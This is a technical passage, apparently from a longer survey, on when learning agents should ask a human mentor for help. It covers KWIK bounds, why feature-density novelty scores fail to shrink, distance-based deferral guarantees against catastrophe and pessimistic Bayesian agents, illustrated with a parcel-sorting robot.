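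Jung and Stone (2012), in *Gaussian processes for sample efficient reinforcement learning with RMAX-like exploration*, built an exploring agent on this idea, giving up theoretical analysis for better performance in practice. Grande, Walsh and How (2014) later proved, in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, that Gaussian processes are KWIK-learnable.

The number of requests is limited because each one adds a minimum amount of information about the function. A request where the variance exceeds $v_0$ adds at least $\frac12\ln(1 + v_0/\sigma^2)$, and the total after $m$ requests is $\frac12\ln\det(I + K/\sigma^2)$. For a very smooth kernel on a bounded region, this total grows only like a power of $\ln m$. That is too slow for every request to keep adding a fixed amount, so eventually no input has variance above $v_0$. With rougher kernels, the total can grow like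 a power of $m$, and the limit on requests is much looser.

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, extends the argument to any set $F$ of candidate functions. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, use a version that starts from sequences of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$. For every $i$ there must be some candidate $f_i$ with

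$$|f_i(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| > \beta \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(x_j) - f^*(x_j)\big)^2 \le \beta^2.$$

In words, $f_i$ nearly matches the truth on all the earlier inputs but is still wrong at the next one. The dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest such sequence for any $\beta$ above $\varepsilon$. It is at most $|F| - 1$ for a finite set $F$ and proportional to $d$ for linear functions of $d$ numbers. The width of a prediction is now the largest gap at $x$ between the current estimate and any candidate that still fits the answers received. Ignoring logarithms, that gap can exceed $\varepsilon$ on at most as many requests as the dimension times the tolerance used for "still fits", divided by $\varepsilon^2$.

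### What the proofs use

Each of these proofs requires that a low score guarantee a small error, and that the answers the agent gets by asking lower the scores until none are high.

The proofs that bound the number of requests rely on a quantity that covers all inputs together and that every request must reduce: the number of surviving candidates, the trace of $Q$, or the information left to gain. A score that shrinks with data at every single input isn't enough by itself, because an adversary with an endless supply of unrelated inputs could present each one once, and every request would be about something new.

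A small width can certify an answer only under realizability, the assumption that the right answer is a linear function of $x$. The matrix $Q$ contains inputs and no labels, so the width falls in the same way whether or not that assumption holds. A feature density also contains no information about errors, apart from the class labels some versions use to group the training examples, so it could certify an answer only with a further assumption that ties the right action to the features. No such assumption can hold if the network has discarded the battery mark, because envelopes with and without the mark then have the same features but belong in different chutes.

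### Why a feature density does not shrink

Suppose engineers duplicate every example in a training set and refit everything. The fitted density stays the same, because a density describes proportions and has to integrate to 1. The uncertainty of a regression falls by half, since as far as the regression can tell, it has twice as many observations. (Duplicates don't really contain new information, but genuinely new examples in the same proportions have the same effect on both quantities.)

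The algebra for a single Gaussian shows where the two part. The squared distance in DDU's score, known as the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top.$$

Its average over the $N$ training points is exactly $d$, the number of features, for every $N$:

$$\frac1N\sum_i D^2(z_i) = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Sigma\big) = d.$$

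More data therefore can't bring the typical distance down. At any fixed $z$, the distance settles at a constant that depends on the proportions of the stream. Now fit an ordinary linear regression with a constant term to the same features. The variance of its prediction at $z$, in units of the noise variance, is the leverage

$$h(z) = \frac{1 + D^2(z)}{N},$$

which averages $(d+1)/N$. Mahalanobis distance and leverage rank inputs identically, and on a benchmark that measures AUROC they would get the same result. But the covariance matrix divides the sum of the data by $N$, and the regression doesn't, so only the leverage falls as roughly $1/N$.

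For the parcel robot, take ten features with a bell-shaped distribution for ordinary parcels, and suppose all battery envelopes land at one point ten standard deviations from the ordinary mean. An envelope's squared distance is then 100, while the 99th percentile for ordinary parcels is about 23. The robot refits a single Gaussian to every parcel it has handled, which it can do without labels. If envelopes make up a share $p$ of those parcels, their squared distance becomes

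$$D^2 = \frac{100\,(1-p)}{1 + 100\,p}.$$

At $p = 0.001$ this is about 91, whether after a thousand parcels or a billion. The robot, with a threshold of 23, asks about all 1,000 envelopes, whereas the coin learner stops after 185.

Refitting on a different set of parcels can cause the opposite failure. Suppose the robot adds only the envelopes it asks about to its original log of 1,000 parcels. Each request then raises the envelopes' share of the data, and the 33rd brings their squared distance below 23. The robot then stops asking, although it needs 185 answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, 33 answers guarantee an estimate of the share of damaged cells only to within about 0.24 at the same confidence, instead of the required 0.1.

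DDU behaves differently because it gives each class its own Gaussian. Once the battery chute has one, an envelope near its middle no longer looks strange, but the envelope's density is still multiplied by the class weight $\pi_c = 0.001$. If there are 50 other chutes with about 2 percent of the parcels each, and every Gaussian has the same spread, an envelope scores $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ higher than a parcel in the same position within an ordinary class. With the threshold at the ordinary 99th percentile, the robot then asks about roughly 7 percent of envelopes forever. The scores can drop only once the covariance matrix has an inverse, which takes at least 11 examples for ten features. This minimum depends on the number of features, not on $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$. A typical network has hundreds of features and would need hundreds of examples, unless engineers stabilize the matrix in some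 way.

An obvious fix is to multiply the density by the number of examples, which subtracts $\ln N$ from the score. This works for a density estimate that follows the data closely, but not for the single Gaussian, whose tail is far too thin. The envelopes' score is about 34 too high, and going from a thousand parcels to a million subtracts only 6.9, so the robot would need around $5\times10^{17}$ parcels.

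Using the sum in place of the average is much better. The leverage, or the width $\lVert Qz\rVert$ computed from features scaled to length at most 1, uses the same quantities as the Mahalanobis distance, and the trace argument limits how many requests it leads to. Only labelled examples may enter the matrix, because otherwise the score would fall as the robot saw unlabelled parcels. The network must also stay frozen, because retraining it changes the features and the old matrix no longer describes them.

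This restores the limit on requests, but accuracy still depends on the linear assumption. Before the robot has seen any envelopes, a log of 1,000 ordinary parcels gives envelopes a leverage of $(1+100)/1000 = 0.101$. The ordinary parcels count as evidence about envelopes because fitting a linear function to them also determines its predictions for envelopes. If the battery mark changes which chute is correct in a way that no ordinary parcel could reveal, the robot will give wrong answers with low uncertainty.

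### Counting neighbours instead

A weaker assumption is that similar inputs have similar answers. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, consider an agent that treats a sequence of patients, each with a list of measurements. They cover the space of measurements with balls of a small radius $r$ and treat everyone in a ball as the same patient. Within each ball, the effect of an action in a given state counts as unknown until the agent has tried it there $m$ times. The radius has to be small enough that differences within a ball can't matter, so the agent must know in advance how fast the answers can change. (Their pseudo-code returns an estimate *below* $m$ visits and "unknown" above it, the same sort of reversal as in the density papers. Their text has it the right way round.)

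This is the coin learner with one counter per neighbourhood, and a robot could apply it to features. Even a rare parcel would cause at most $m$ requests per ball. But the number of balls grows as $1/r^d$. Ten features with each range cut into ten pieces give ten billion cells, though the robot makes requests only in the cells that parcels fall into. Modi and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that can assume only smoothness, the number of episodes with poor decisions must grow at least in proportion to the number of balls.

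### The price of never being wrong

Some simple rules are very hard to learn without mistakes. Suppose a parcel belongs in the hazard chute only if it carries every mark on an unknown list, drawn from $n$ possible marks. A mistake-bound agent can learn this kind of rule, called a Boolean conjunction, with at most $n + 1$ mistakes by answering "not hazardous" whenever it is unsure. Li and colleagues note that a KWIK agent may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ requests.

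If the $n$ marks are divided into pairs and the robot sees only parcels that carry exactly one mark from each pair, there are $2^{n/2}$ possible parcels. The conjunction that lists all of a parcel's marks is true of that parcel and false of all the others. So even if the operator has answered "not hazardous" every time, the next new parcel could still be the hazardous one, and the robot has to ask again. With 40 marks, the robot may have to make about a million requests, while an agent that guesses makes at most 41 mistakes.

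Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, asked how much a few permitted mistakes would help. Their algorithm for yes-or-no questions also keeps a list of surviving candidates, but it makes a request only if the minority opinion among them is large. If the minority is small, it goes with the majority. A mistake then leaves only the small minority on the list, while a request always removes a large group. For $k$ permitted mistakes, this takes at most $(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1)}$ requests. With a million candidates:

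| Permitted mistakes | Most requests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |

A refinement lowers the maximum number of requests to about 1,414 when one mistake is permitted. With 20 permitted mistakes, simple majority voting needs no requests. This large reduction is useful if a mistake only sends a parcel to the wrong town, but not if the first mistake starts a fire. The method also needs feedback on steps where it makes no request. For the parcel robot, that feedback would have to come from a later inspection that reports misrouted parcels.

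The realizability assumption is harder to relax. If every rule on the robot's list ignores battery marks, all the candidates may agree that a battery envelope goes wherever padded envelopes go. The robot then makes no requests about envelopes and misroutes all 1,000. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the limit on requests should hold even when the true function is missing from $H$, but the answers need not be accurate. An agent with wrong assumptions can therefore stop asking within the limit, so a declining number of requests is no evidence that it has learned the right thing. The enumeration algorithm can detect that $H$ lacks the true function if a mentor's answer eliminates its last candidate, but it asks the mentor only when candidates disagree.

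Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) addressed it in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* by allowing for the error of the best approximation in $H$. A learner that is efficient in this sense still yields an efficient reinforcement-learning agent, but they found that learning can become substantially slower, even for simple problems.

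### Asking only when the choice is in doubt

KWIK asks for accurate numbers, whereas a robot often just has to pick the better of two actions. Sekhari and colleagues designed an algorithm around this difference. In its simplest form there are two actions, and a function with values between −1 and 1 gives the mentor's preference: its sign is the better action, and its size, the margin, is how much more often a noisy mentor would choose that action than the other. The agent has an estimate $\hat f(x)$ and a width $\Delta(x)$, which with high probability is at least as large as the estimate's error. It makes a request when

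$$|\hat f(x)| \le \Delta(x).$$

If the estimate is further from zero than that, the true preference has the same sign, so the agent already knows which action is better.

On the smeared label, where chute 4 is right 80 percent of the time, the margin is 0.6. To establish that chute 4 is the better choice, the robot needs to estimate that probability only to within 0.3. By Hoeffding's inequality this takes about 21 requests, or somewhat more because the robot checks again after every answer. It will still misroute one in five of those parcels, as would anyone choosing from the image alone. If the two chutes were equally likely, the width would never fall below the margin and the robot might ask every time, although the two choices would then be equally good.

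Sekhari and colleagues bound both the agent's mistakes and its requests for help. If the margin is always above some $\varepsilon$ and $F$ is finite, the agent makes at most about $\ln|F|/\varepsilon$ more mistakes than the best choices under the mentor's true preferences, and at most about $\mathfrak{E}\ln|F|/\varepsilon^2$ requests, where $\mathfrak{E}$ is the eluder dimension. The bound on mistakes doesn't contain the eluder dimension, so for a complicated class of functions the agent asks more but stays nearly as accurate. If inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, the bound for a variant of the algorithm replaces the eluder dimension with a quantity that is never larger.

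Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Sekhari and colleagues construct a class of $\sqrt T$ functions for which any algorithm that makes fewer than $\sqrt T$ requests in $T$ steps must make at least $\sqrt T$ extra mistakes in some case. For a million steps, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

They also apply the method to an agent that acts over many steps, where each action affects what it sees next. They prove that when the mentor's choices are noisy, learning from recorded demonstrations alone can take a number of examples exponential in the length of the task, while an agent that can ask along the way avoids this. On a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, with neural networks as the function class, their agent performed as well as one that asks at every step, and it made far fewer requests. The theorem assumes that the function class contains the mentor's true preferences, and that the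 agent can compute the largest disagreement among functions in the class that still fit the data. With neural networks, the agent has to approximate that maximum.

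## Asking when the mentor has shown nothing similar

An agent can avoid searching a whole class of functions for disagreements if it measures how far the current input is from earlier ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give a guarantee for an agent that uses such distances. It asks for help when the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a similar enough situation. They say the score of an out-of-distribution detector, another name for a novelty score, could replace the distance. This guarantee comes closest to covering an agent that asks whenever a novelty score is high.

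### Local generalization

Write $\pi^m(x)$ for the mentor's action at input $x$, and $\mu_t(x,a)$ for the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $a$. Local generalization is the assumption that for some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

Both terms on the left are chances of avoiding catastrophe at the input $x$. The first is for the mentor's action at $x$, and the second is for the mentor's action at $x'$. Suppose $L = 0.5$ and the current parcel is at distance 0.01 from one that the operator sent to chute 4. If the robot sends the current parcel to chute 4 as well, the chance of a fire is at most 0.005 higher than with the operator's own choice for that parcel.

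When the mentor always takes the safest action, local generalization follows from a more familiar assumption, that the safety of each action changes by at most $\ell\lVert x-x'\rVert$ between inputs $x$ and $x'$. At $x'$, the mentor's action is at least as safe as the action it takes at $x$. The safety of each of these two actions changes by at most $\ell\lVert x-x'\rVert$ between the inputs, so at $x$ the action from $x'$ is less safe than the mentor's by at most $2\ell\lVert x-x'\rVert$, and $L = 2\ell$ is enough.

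Whether the assumption holds depends on how numbers encode the situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, an encoding that stored size as a single number might violate the assumption, and a better encoding would put the two spots far apart. For the parcel robot, a good encoding puts a padded envelope with a battery mark far from the same envelope without one, although the images differ in only a few pixels. The agent needs only the distances, and doesn't have to know $L$ or construct the encoding.

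Some assumption like this is unavoidable. If every action except the mentor's were certain to cause a catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that an agent whose request rate falls to zero can't reliably do so, even if the inputs are spread out and the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

### Why similarity alone is not enough

Local generalization still doesn't protect an agent that asks rarely. Define regret as the mentor's chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe minus the agent's. For any agent whose number of requests grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1 as $T$ grows. The mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is nearly certain to cause one. This holds even if the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them, and $L$, in advance.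 (In their conference slides, Plaut, Zhu and Russell use the difference between the logarithms of the two chances. That version of regret has no upper limit, so the limit of 1 applies only to the difference between the chances themselves.)

The proof constructs a world in which guessing is dangerous. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $m$ equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is right there. The right action never causes a catastrophe. The wrong action causes one with probability $L$ times the distance from the input to the nearest edge of its section, which rises from 0 at the edges to $L/(2m)$ in the middle. Any input in another section is at least as far away as that edge, so local generalization holds. But an answer in one section gives no information about the coin in any other.

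The number of sections has to be larger than the number of requests, or the agent could ask once in each section. It also has to be smaller than the number of steps. With as many sections as steps, each wrong action would do so little harm that an agent that was wrong at every step would still have at least about a 61 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe when $L = 1$.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests in a million steps, and there are $m = \sqrt{1{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 31,600, sections. The agent never asks for help in at least 30,600 of them, and there it is wrong half the time on average. That makes about 484,000 wrong actions, each with an average danger of one in 126,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2 percent. With a billion steps and 31,600 requests, the same construction gives a chance of about one in four billion.

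This world is so hard because the mentor's policy could be any pattern of right actions over the sections. One measure of this freedom is a policy class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of two actions. In the construction, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows with the length of the run.

The positive theorems therefore assume that the agent knows a class of limited complexity that contains the mentor's policy. A finite VC dimension $d$ is enough if the inputs are spread out. If an adversary chooses the inputs, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when it sees the correct answer after every step. This requirement is much stronger. For example, the rules "hazardous if heavier than $w$" have a VC dimension of 1 but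 an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep presenting weights between the heaviest parcel known to be safe and the lightest known to be hazardous.

### The agent

The agent uses a default learner, which tries to predict the mentor's action, and a record of the mentor's answers. In the later version by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, a step goes as follows.

1. The default learner proposes an action $a$ for the current input $x$.
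2. The agent looks up the recorded inputs at which the mentor took that same action, and finds the distance from $x$ to the nearest one.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, or there is no such input, the agent asks for help. It takes the mentor's action and adds the input and the answer to the record.
4. Otherwise it takes action $a$.

The agent also asks at random with a small probability $p$ at each step, however familiar the input is. The mentor's answers to these random queries train the default learner. One suitable learner starts with a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class, gives each policy a weight, and lowers the weights of those whose actions differ from the mentor's.

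The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but it must always take the same action at the same input. An operator who opens battery envelopes and finds damaged cells in only some of them breaks this requirement if the image looks the same either way. The coin learner from knows-what-it-knows learning handles that case by asking 185 times, but this agent treats one nearby answer as enough.

### Few mistakes, each of them cheap

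The first half of the safety proof bounds how often the default learner proposes the wrong action. When inputs are spread out, the learner would make on the order of $d \ln T$ mistakes if the mentor corrected it after every step. It gets corrections on only a random fraction $p$ of the steps, so it can make about $1/p$ times as many. $R$ denotes the resulting bound.

The other half limits the cost of each mistake. If the agent acts on a proposal $a$, the mentor has taken $a$ at some recorded input $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. By local generalization,

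$$\mu_t(x, a) = \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x')) \ge \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - L\varepsilon.$$

The total added chance of catastrophe is therefore at most $L\varepsilon R$. The agent can make a mistake only near a boundary between the mentor's choices, because the mentor takes different actions at $x$ and $x'$.

The guarantee needs both halves. A good learner without the distance check makes few mistakes, but the first could burn down the warehouse. A distance check with a poor learner could allow a loss of $L\varepsilon$ at every step. Keeping the total small would require $\varepsilon$ to be much smaller than $1/T$. Even if the inputs were points on a line of length 1, spacing answers that closely would take more than $T$ requests. A novelty score can therefore limit the damage from each mistake, but the guarantee also needs a learner with its own proof.

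The last step is to count the requests. About $pT$ are random, and at most $R$ more come from wrong proposals. The rest come from right proposals with no similar precedent. For any one action, the inputs that cause these requests must all be more than $\varepsilon$ apart, since otherwise the earlier answer would have made the later request unnecessary. In $n$ dimensions, a region of diameter $D$ can contain only about $(D/\varepsilon)^n$ such points, ignoring a constant that depends on $n$. Plaut, Zhu and Russell warn against applying this argument to all requests at once. Even after the mentor has answered at some input, the agent can ask there again if the learner proposes a wrong action, because the record may contain no similar input where the mentor took that action.

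The available room plays the same role here as the trace of the matrix $Q$ did for linear regression. Each unprecedented input with a correct proposal uses up some of the room, until none is left. The region can be any size, but the limit on requests grows with its diameter.

### What the bounds allow in a million steps

With $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $p = T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues get an added chance of catastrophe of order

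$$L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

and a number of requests of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

apart from logarithms and factors for the policy class and the inputs. As $T$ grows, both the added chance of catastrophe and the rate of requests go to zero. For a million steps and a region of diameter 1, ignoring all constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

| Dimensions | Threshold $\varepsilon$ | Wrong proposals | Added chance of catastrophe | Requests |
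|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32 | $0.03L$ | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | $0.10L$ | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 1.9 | $0.53L$ | 534,000 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 1.1 | $0.93L$ | 934,000 |

The agent asks on 10 percent of the steps in two dimensions and on 93 percent in 100 dimensions, where it counts two inputs as similar even when they are nearly a diameter apart. In ten dimensions, the run would have to last $10^{22}$ steps to bring the added chance of catastrophe down to $0.1L$.

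The constants matter too. The factor $\ln T$ is about 14 for a million steps, which would raise the harm bound in two dimensions above 1 for $L = 1$. For more than two actions, the standard method runs one copy of the learner per action, which multiplies the bounds by the number of actions. With 51 chutes, the limit of 100,000 requests becomes 5.1 million, more than the number of parcels.

The original algorithm by Plaut, Zhu and Russell makes a different trade-off. It adds a chance of catastrophe of order $L\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and makes a number of requests of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. In two dimensions, these are about $0.06L$ and 251,000.

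They also give an algorithm for inputs on a line that has explicit constants and no default learner. It assumes that the mentor's policy splits the line into at most $K$ segments, each with one action. The agent covers the line with buckets of length $1/g$, asks about the first input in each bucket, and copies that answer for later ones. After a bucket has handled $T/g$ inputs, the agent splits it in half and asks again when an input falls in a half that has no answer yet. Copying can only go wrong in a bucket that contains a boundary between segments, and these buckets get shorter the more often they are used. The agent makes at most $(D+4)g$ requests, and the added chance of catastrophe is at most $2LKT/g^2$. With $D = 1$, $K = 2$, $g = 10{,}000$ and a million steps, these bounds are 50,000 requests and $0.04L$. They hold even if an adversary chooses the inputs, so this agent can learn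 the weight rule despite the rule's infinite Littlestone dimension.

The general algorithm is also impractical to run. Its default learner may need a weight for each of $(41T)^d$ policies, which is about $10^{76}$ when $T$ is a million steps and $d = 10$. Engineers would probably use a neural network instead. They could still limit how bad each mistake could be, but would lose the proof that mistakes are few.

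### When actions change what comes next

The guarantee so far compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs. But if a misrouted parcel jams a chute, the robot will face situations that the operator would have avoided. This kind of problem can be described by a Markov decision process, in which the agent's state $s$ and action $a$ at each step determine the probabilities $P(s,a)$ of the next state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues start the mentor and the agent from the same distribution of states, run each separately for $T$ steps, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven on the first step and the agent ends up in Hell, the comparison counts the difference in their rewards at every remaining step.

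The proof assumes local generalization for the transitions: copying the mentor's action from $s'$ in state $s$ changes the probability of any event at the next step by at most $L\lVert s-s'\rVert$. The algorithm stays the same. The proof uses the fact that the agent never observes $\mu_t$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent therefore behaves the same way whatever $\mu_t$ is, so its guarantee holds for every $\mu_t$ that satisfies local generalization.

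One can therefore choose any set of states at each step and call it a catastrophe if the next state falls outside that set. Let $r$ be the limit on the total added chance of catastrophe. The agent's and the mentor's actions may give different chances of landing in the chosen sets, but these differences add up to at most $r$ over the run. So at any step, the probability that the agent is in a given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most $r$.

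If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy local generalization, the agent's expected total reward is at most $(T+1)r$ below the mentor's. Without that condition on rewards, a slightly different argument gives a bound of the same order. In two dimensions, with $r = 0.1L$, the agent loses at most about $100{,}000L$ out of a possible million.

The agent doesn't need resets or the ability to recover from its mistakes. Kosoy's guarantee for delegative reinforcement learning also allows irreversible mistakes, but it assumes a finite number of states, and its bound on lost reward grows in proportion to that number. This makes the guarantee a poor fit for a robot whose camera never produces exactly the same image twice.

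### What a feature map must preserve

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out that their algorithm relies on exact distances, which amounts to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Nobody has one. A robot that compares features has only the distances $\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert$, where $f$ is the trained network without its last layer. The proof still works if there are constants $0 < c \le C$ such that for all inputs

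$$c\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; C\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance for which local generalization holds.

The lower constant enters the harm bound. The agent now acts when the nearest recorded features are within $\varepsilon$, so the true distance is at most $\varepsilon/c$. Each mistake then costs at most $L\varepsilon/c$, and the total added chance of catastrophe is at most

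$$\frac{L\varepsilon R}{c}.$$

The upper constant enters the request bound. Inputs whose features are more than $\varepsilon$ apart have a true distance of more than $\varepsilon/C$, which leaves room for about

$$\left(\frac{CD}{\varepsilon}\right)^{n}$$

of them per action. The exponent $n$ is still the dimension of the original encoding, so a network with 512 features doesn't by itself turn a two-dimensional problem into a 512-dimensional one.

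As long as $c$ and $C$ stay fixed while $T$ grows, the powers of $T$ don't change. In a finite run, though, a large ratio $C/c$ can greatly raise the limit on requests for help. To restore the original harm bound, the agent would have to lower its threshold to $c\varepsilon$, which multiplies the maximum number of unprecedented inputs by $(C/c)^n$. With a ratio of 10 in two dimensions, the limit on this kind of request over a million steps rises from 10,000 to a million, so the agent could ask at every step. In ten dimensions, the same ratio multiplies the maximum by ten billion. Multiplying all the features by a constant doesn't help, because it changes $c$ and $C$ by the same factor.

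If the network has discarded the battery mark, $c$ is zero and the harm bound is infinite. The robot then finds a perfect match for the battery envelope among the ordinary ones and doesn't ask. But the lower condition is stricter than the proof requires, because the proof still works if local generalization holds in the features themselves, with some constant in place of $L/c$. So a network can ignore the colour of the packing tape as long as the colour never affects which chute is safe.

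A failure of the upper condition is less dangerous. If a slight change in lighting moves a parcel's features a long way, the robot will keep asking about parcels nearly identical to ones the operator has already handled. This wastes the operator's time, but the harm bound still holds.

The proof still holds if the measured distances are wrong by a constant factor, but not if they are wrong by a constant amount. If the measured distance can be too small by $e$, each mistake can cause up to $L(\varepsilon + e)$ of harm. The agent can shrink $\varepsilon$ for longer runs, but it can't shrink $e$. In two dimensions, with about 10 mistakes in a million steps, an error of 0.05 adds about $0.5L$ to the harm bound. With 32 mistakes in a billion steps, it adds $1.6L$. Engineers have to test whether a trained network comes close to meeting these conditions.

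### Where density and distance disagree

Even with perfect features, low density differs from a large distance to the nearest example. Suppose two of the robot's features are the cosine and sine of a parcel's angle on the belt. Parcels at all angles then form a ring of radius 1. A round tin has no angle, and the network might place it in the empty centre.

A Gaussian fitted to the ring has its mean at the centre and a variance of 1/2 in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance at radius $r$ is $2r^2$, which is 2 on the ring and 0 at the centre. The density at the centre is therefore $e$ (about 2.7) times the density on the ring. The tin gets the lowest possible novelty score, so no threshold will make the robot ask about it without also asking about every ordinary parcel. The distance to the nearest example gives the opposite ranking. With 1,000 parcels evenly spaced around the ring,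 a new parcel on the ring is within about 0.003 of one of them, while the tin is at distance 1 from all of them. DUQ's score would fail in the same way with these features, because its centroid is also an average.

A more flexible density can come close to the distance. Take the $N$ recorded inputs at which the mentor chose action $a$, with features $z_i$, and place a narrow bump of width $h$ on each:

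$$k_a(z) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N e^{-\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2/(2h^2)}.$$

If $\rho$ is the distance from $z$ to the nearest $z_i$, the largest term in the sum is $e^{-\rho^2/(2h^2)}$. The average can't exceed this term or be less than $1/N$ of it, so

$$\rho^2 \;\le\; -2h^2 \ln k_a(z) \;\le\; \rho^2 + 2h^2\ln N.$$

An agent that asks whenever the middle expression exceeds $\varepsilon^2$ never acts at a distance greater than $\varepsilon$, so the harm bound holds in full. It may ask a little too early, for example at a distance of $0.88\varepsilon$ when $h = \varepsilon/10$ and there are 100,000 recorded inputs. This raises the limit on requests about unprecedented inputs by 30 percent in two dimensions and by a factor of 3.7 in ten. A single Gaussian has no such guarantee, because its width comes from the spread of the whole dataset.

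An overall density also doesn't depend on the proposed action. Suppose the operator has sent 50 battery envelopes to the hazard chute, but the default learner still proposes the chute for padded envelopes. Battery envelopes are now familiar, so a robot that refits its density may find nothing unusual about the next one and misroute it. The agent with the distance guarantee looks for a similar parcel that went to the proposed chute and asks again if it finds none.

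DDU fits a separate Gaussian to each class but then adds them together, which loses this information. If the class labels are the mentor's actions, engineers could instead use only the Gaussian of the proposed class. A battery envelope would then look unusual for the padded-envelope chute, which fixes part of the problem. But each class can still contain a ring or some other gap, and the scores still don't fall towards zero as the mentor answers more requests. DUQ's score already refers to the class the network predicts, so it doesn't need this change.

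The threshold must also be stricter for longer runs. In two dimensions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 for a million steps and 0.001 for a billion. An agent that kept the threshold at 0.01 for a billion steps would have a harm bound of about $0.3L$ instead of $0.03L$. The usual percentile threshold doesn't depend on the length of the run. Engineers could tighten it for longer runs, but lowering it from the 99th to the 90th percentile of a Gaussian's scores makes the robot ask for help with about a tenth of ordinary parcels for as long as it runs. With nearest-neighbour distances, a stricter threshold also causes more requests, but each answer fills a gap and makes later requests nearby less likely.

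Engineers could fill many of these gaps before the robot starts. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues assume that the agent begins with no data, and they suggest that an initial dataset could reduce the number of requests considerably. If a log of the mentor's choices already covers the space finely, the agent can use a small $\varepsilon$ without having to make requests throughout the space. Each mistake can then do less harm, so the agent can make more of them and ask at random less often. In two dimensions, a log of about a million parcels could cover the space at a spacing of 0.001. The agent could then ask at random on 1 percent of steps instead of 10 percent and still have a harm bound of about $0.1L$. The parcel robot's log of 1,000 parcels is much too small for this and may contain no battery envelopes. But if the features preserve the battery mark, the first battery envelope will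 be far from everything in the log, and the robot will ask about it.

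## Bayesian pessimistic agents and how often they ask

An agent that copies the nearest recorded answer depends on that answer staying right. Cohen and Hutter point out that in a complex world situations hardly ever recur exactly, and that an action that was safe for the mentor last month may be dangerous now. Their agent keeps a list of possible explanations for everything it has observed, and judges each action by how badly it would turn out if the least favourable plausible explanation were true. It does not use distances or local generalization.

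Each explanation is a world-model, a rule that gives the probability of every possible next observation and reward, given the whole history and the agent's next action. The list can be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered, and it must contain the true world, $\mu$. That last requirement is the realizability assumption again, although the list can include every world that a computer program could simulate.

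### Planning for the worst plausible world

Every world-model $\nu$ starts with a prior weight $w(\nu)$, and the weights add up to 1. At each step, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the model assigned to what just happened, then rescales the results to add up to 1 again, which gives the posterior weights. A model that assigned a low probability to what happened loses weight, and one that assigned it zero probability has zero weight from then on.

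The agent then adds up the posterior weights from the largest down and stops as soon as the total exceeds a chosen share $\beta$. The models it has counted form the plausible set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$. It follows the policy that does best in the worst of them:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

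Suppose the parcel robot sees its first battery mark and has three world-models left.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of chute 4 | Value of hazard chute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the mark makes no difference | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B: marked envelopes can burn in chute 4 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| C: rewards stop forever once anyone sorts a marked envelope | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that averaged over the models would value chute 4 at 0.82 and the hazard chute at 0.60, so it would choose chute 4. With $\beta = 0.85$ the pessimistic agent also chooses chute 4, because the plausible set contains only model A. With $\beta = 0.95$ the set also contains B. The worst case for chute 4 falls to 0.1, so the agent picks the hazard chute, whose worst case is 0.6. With $\beta = 0.99$ the set contains all three models, and every action has a worst case of zero.

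### The request rule and its limits

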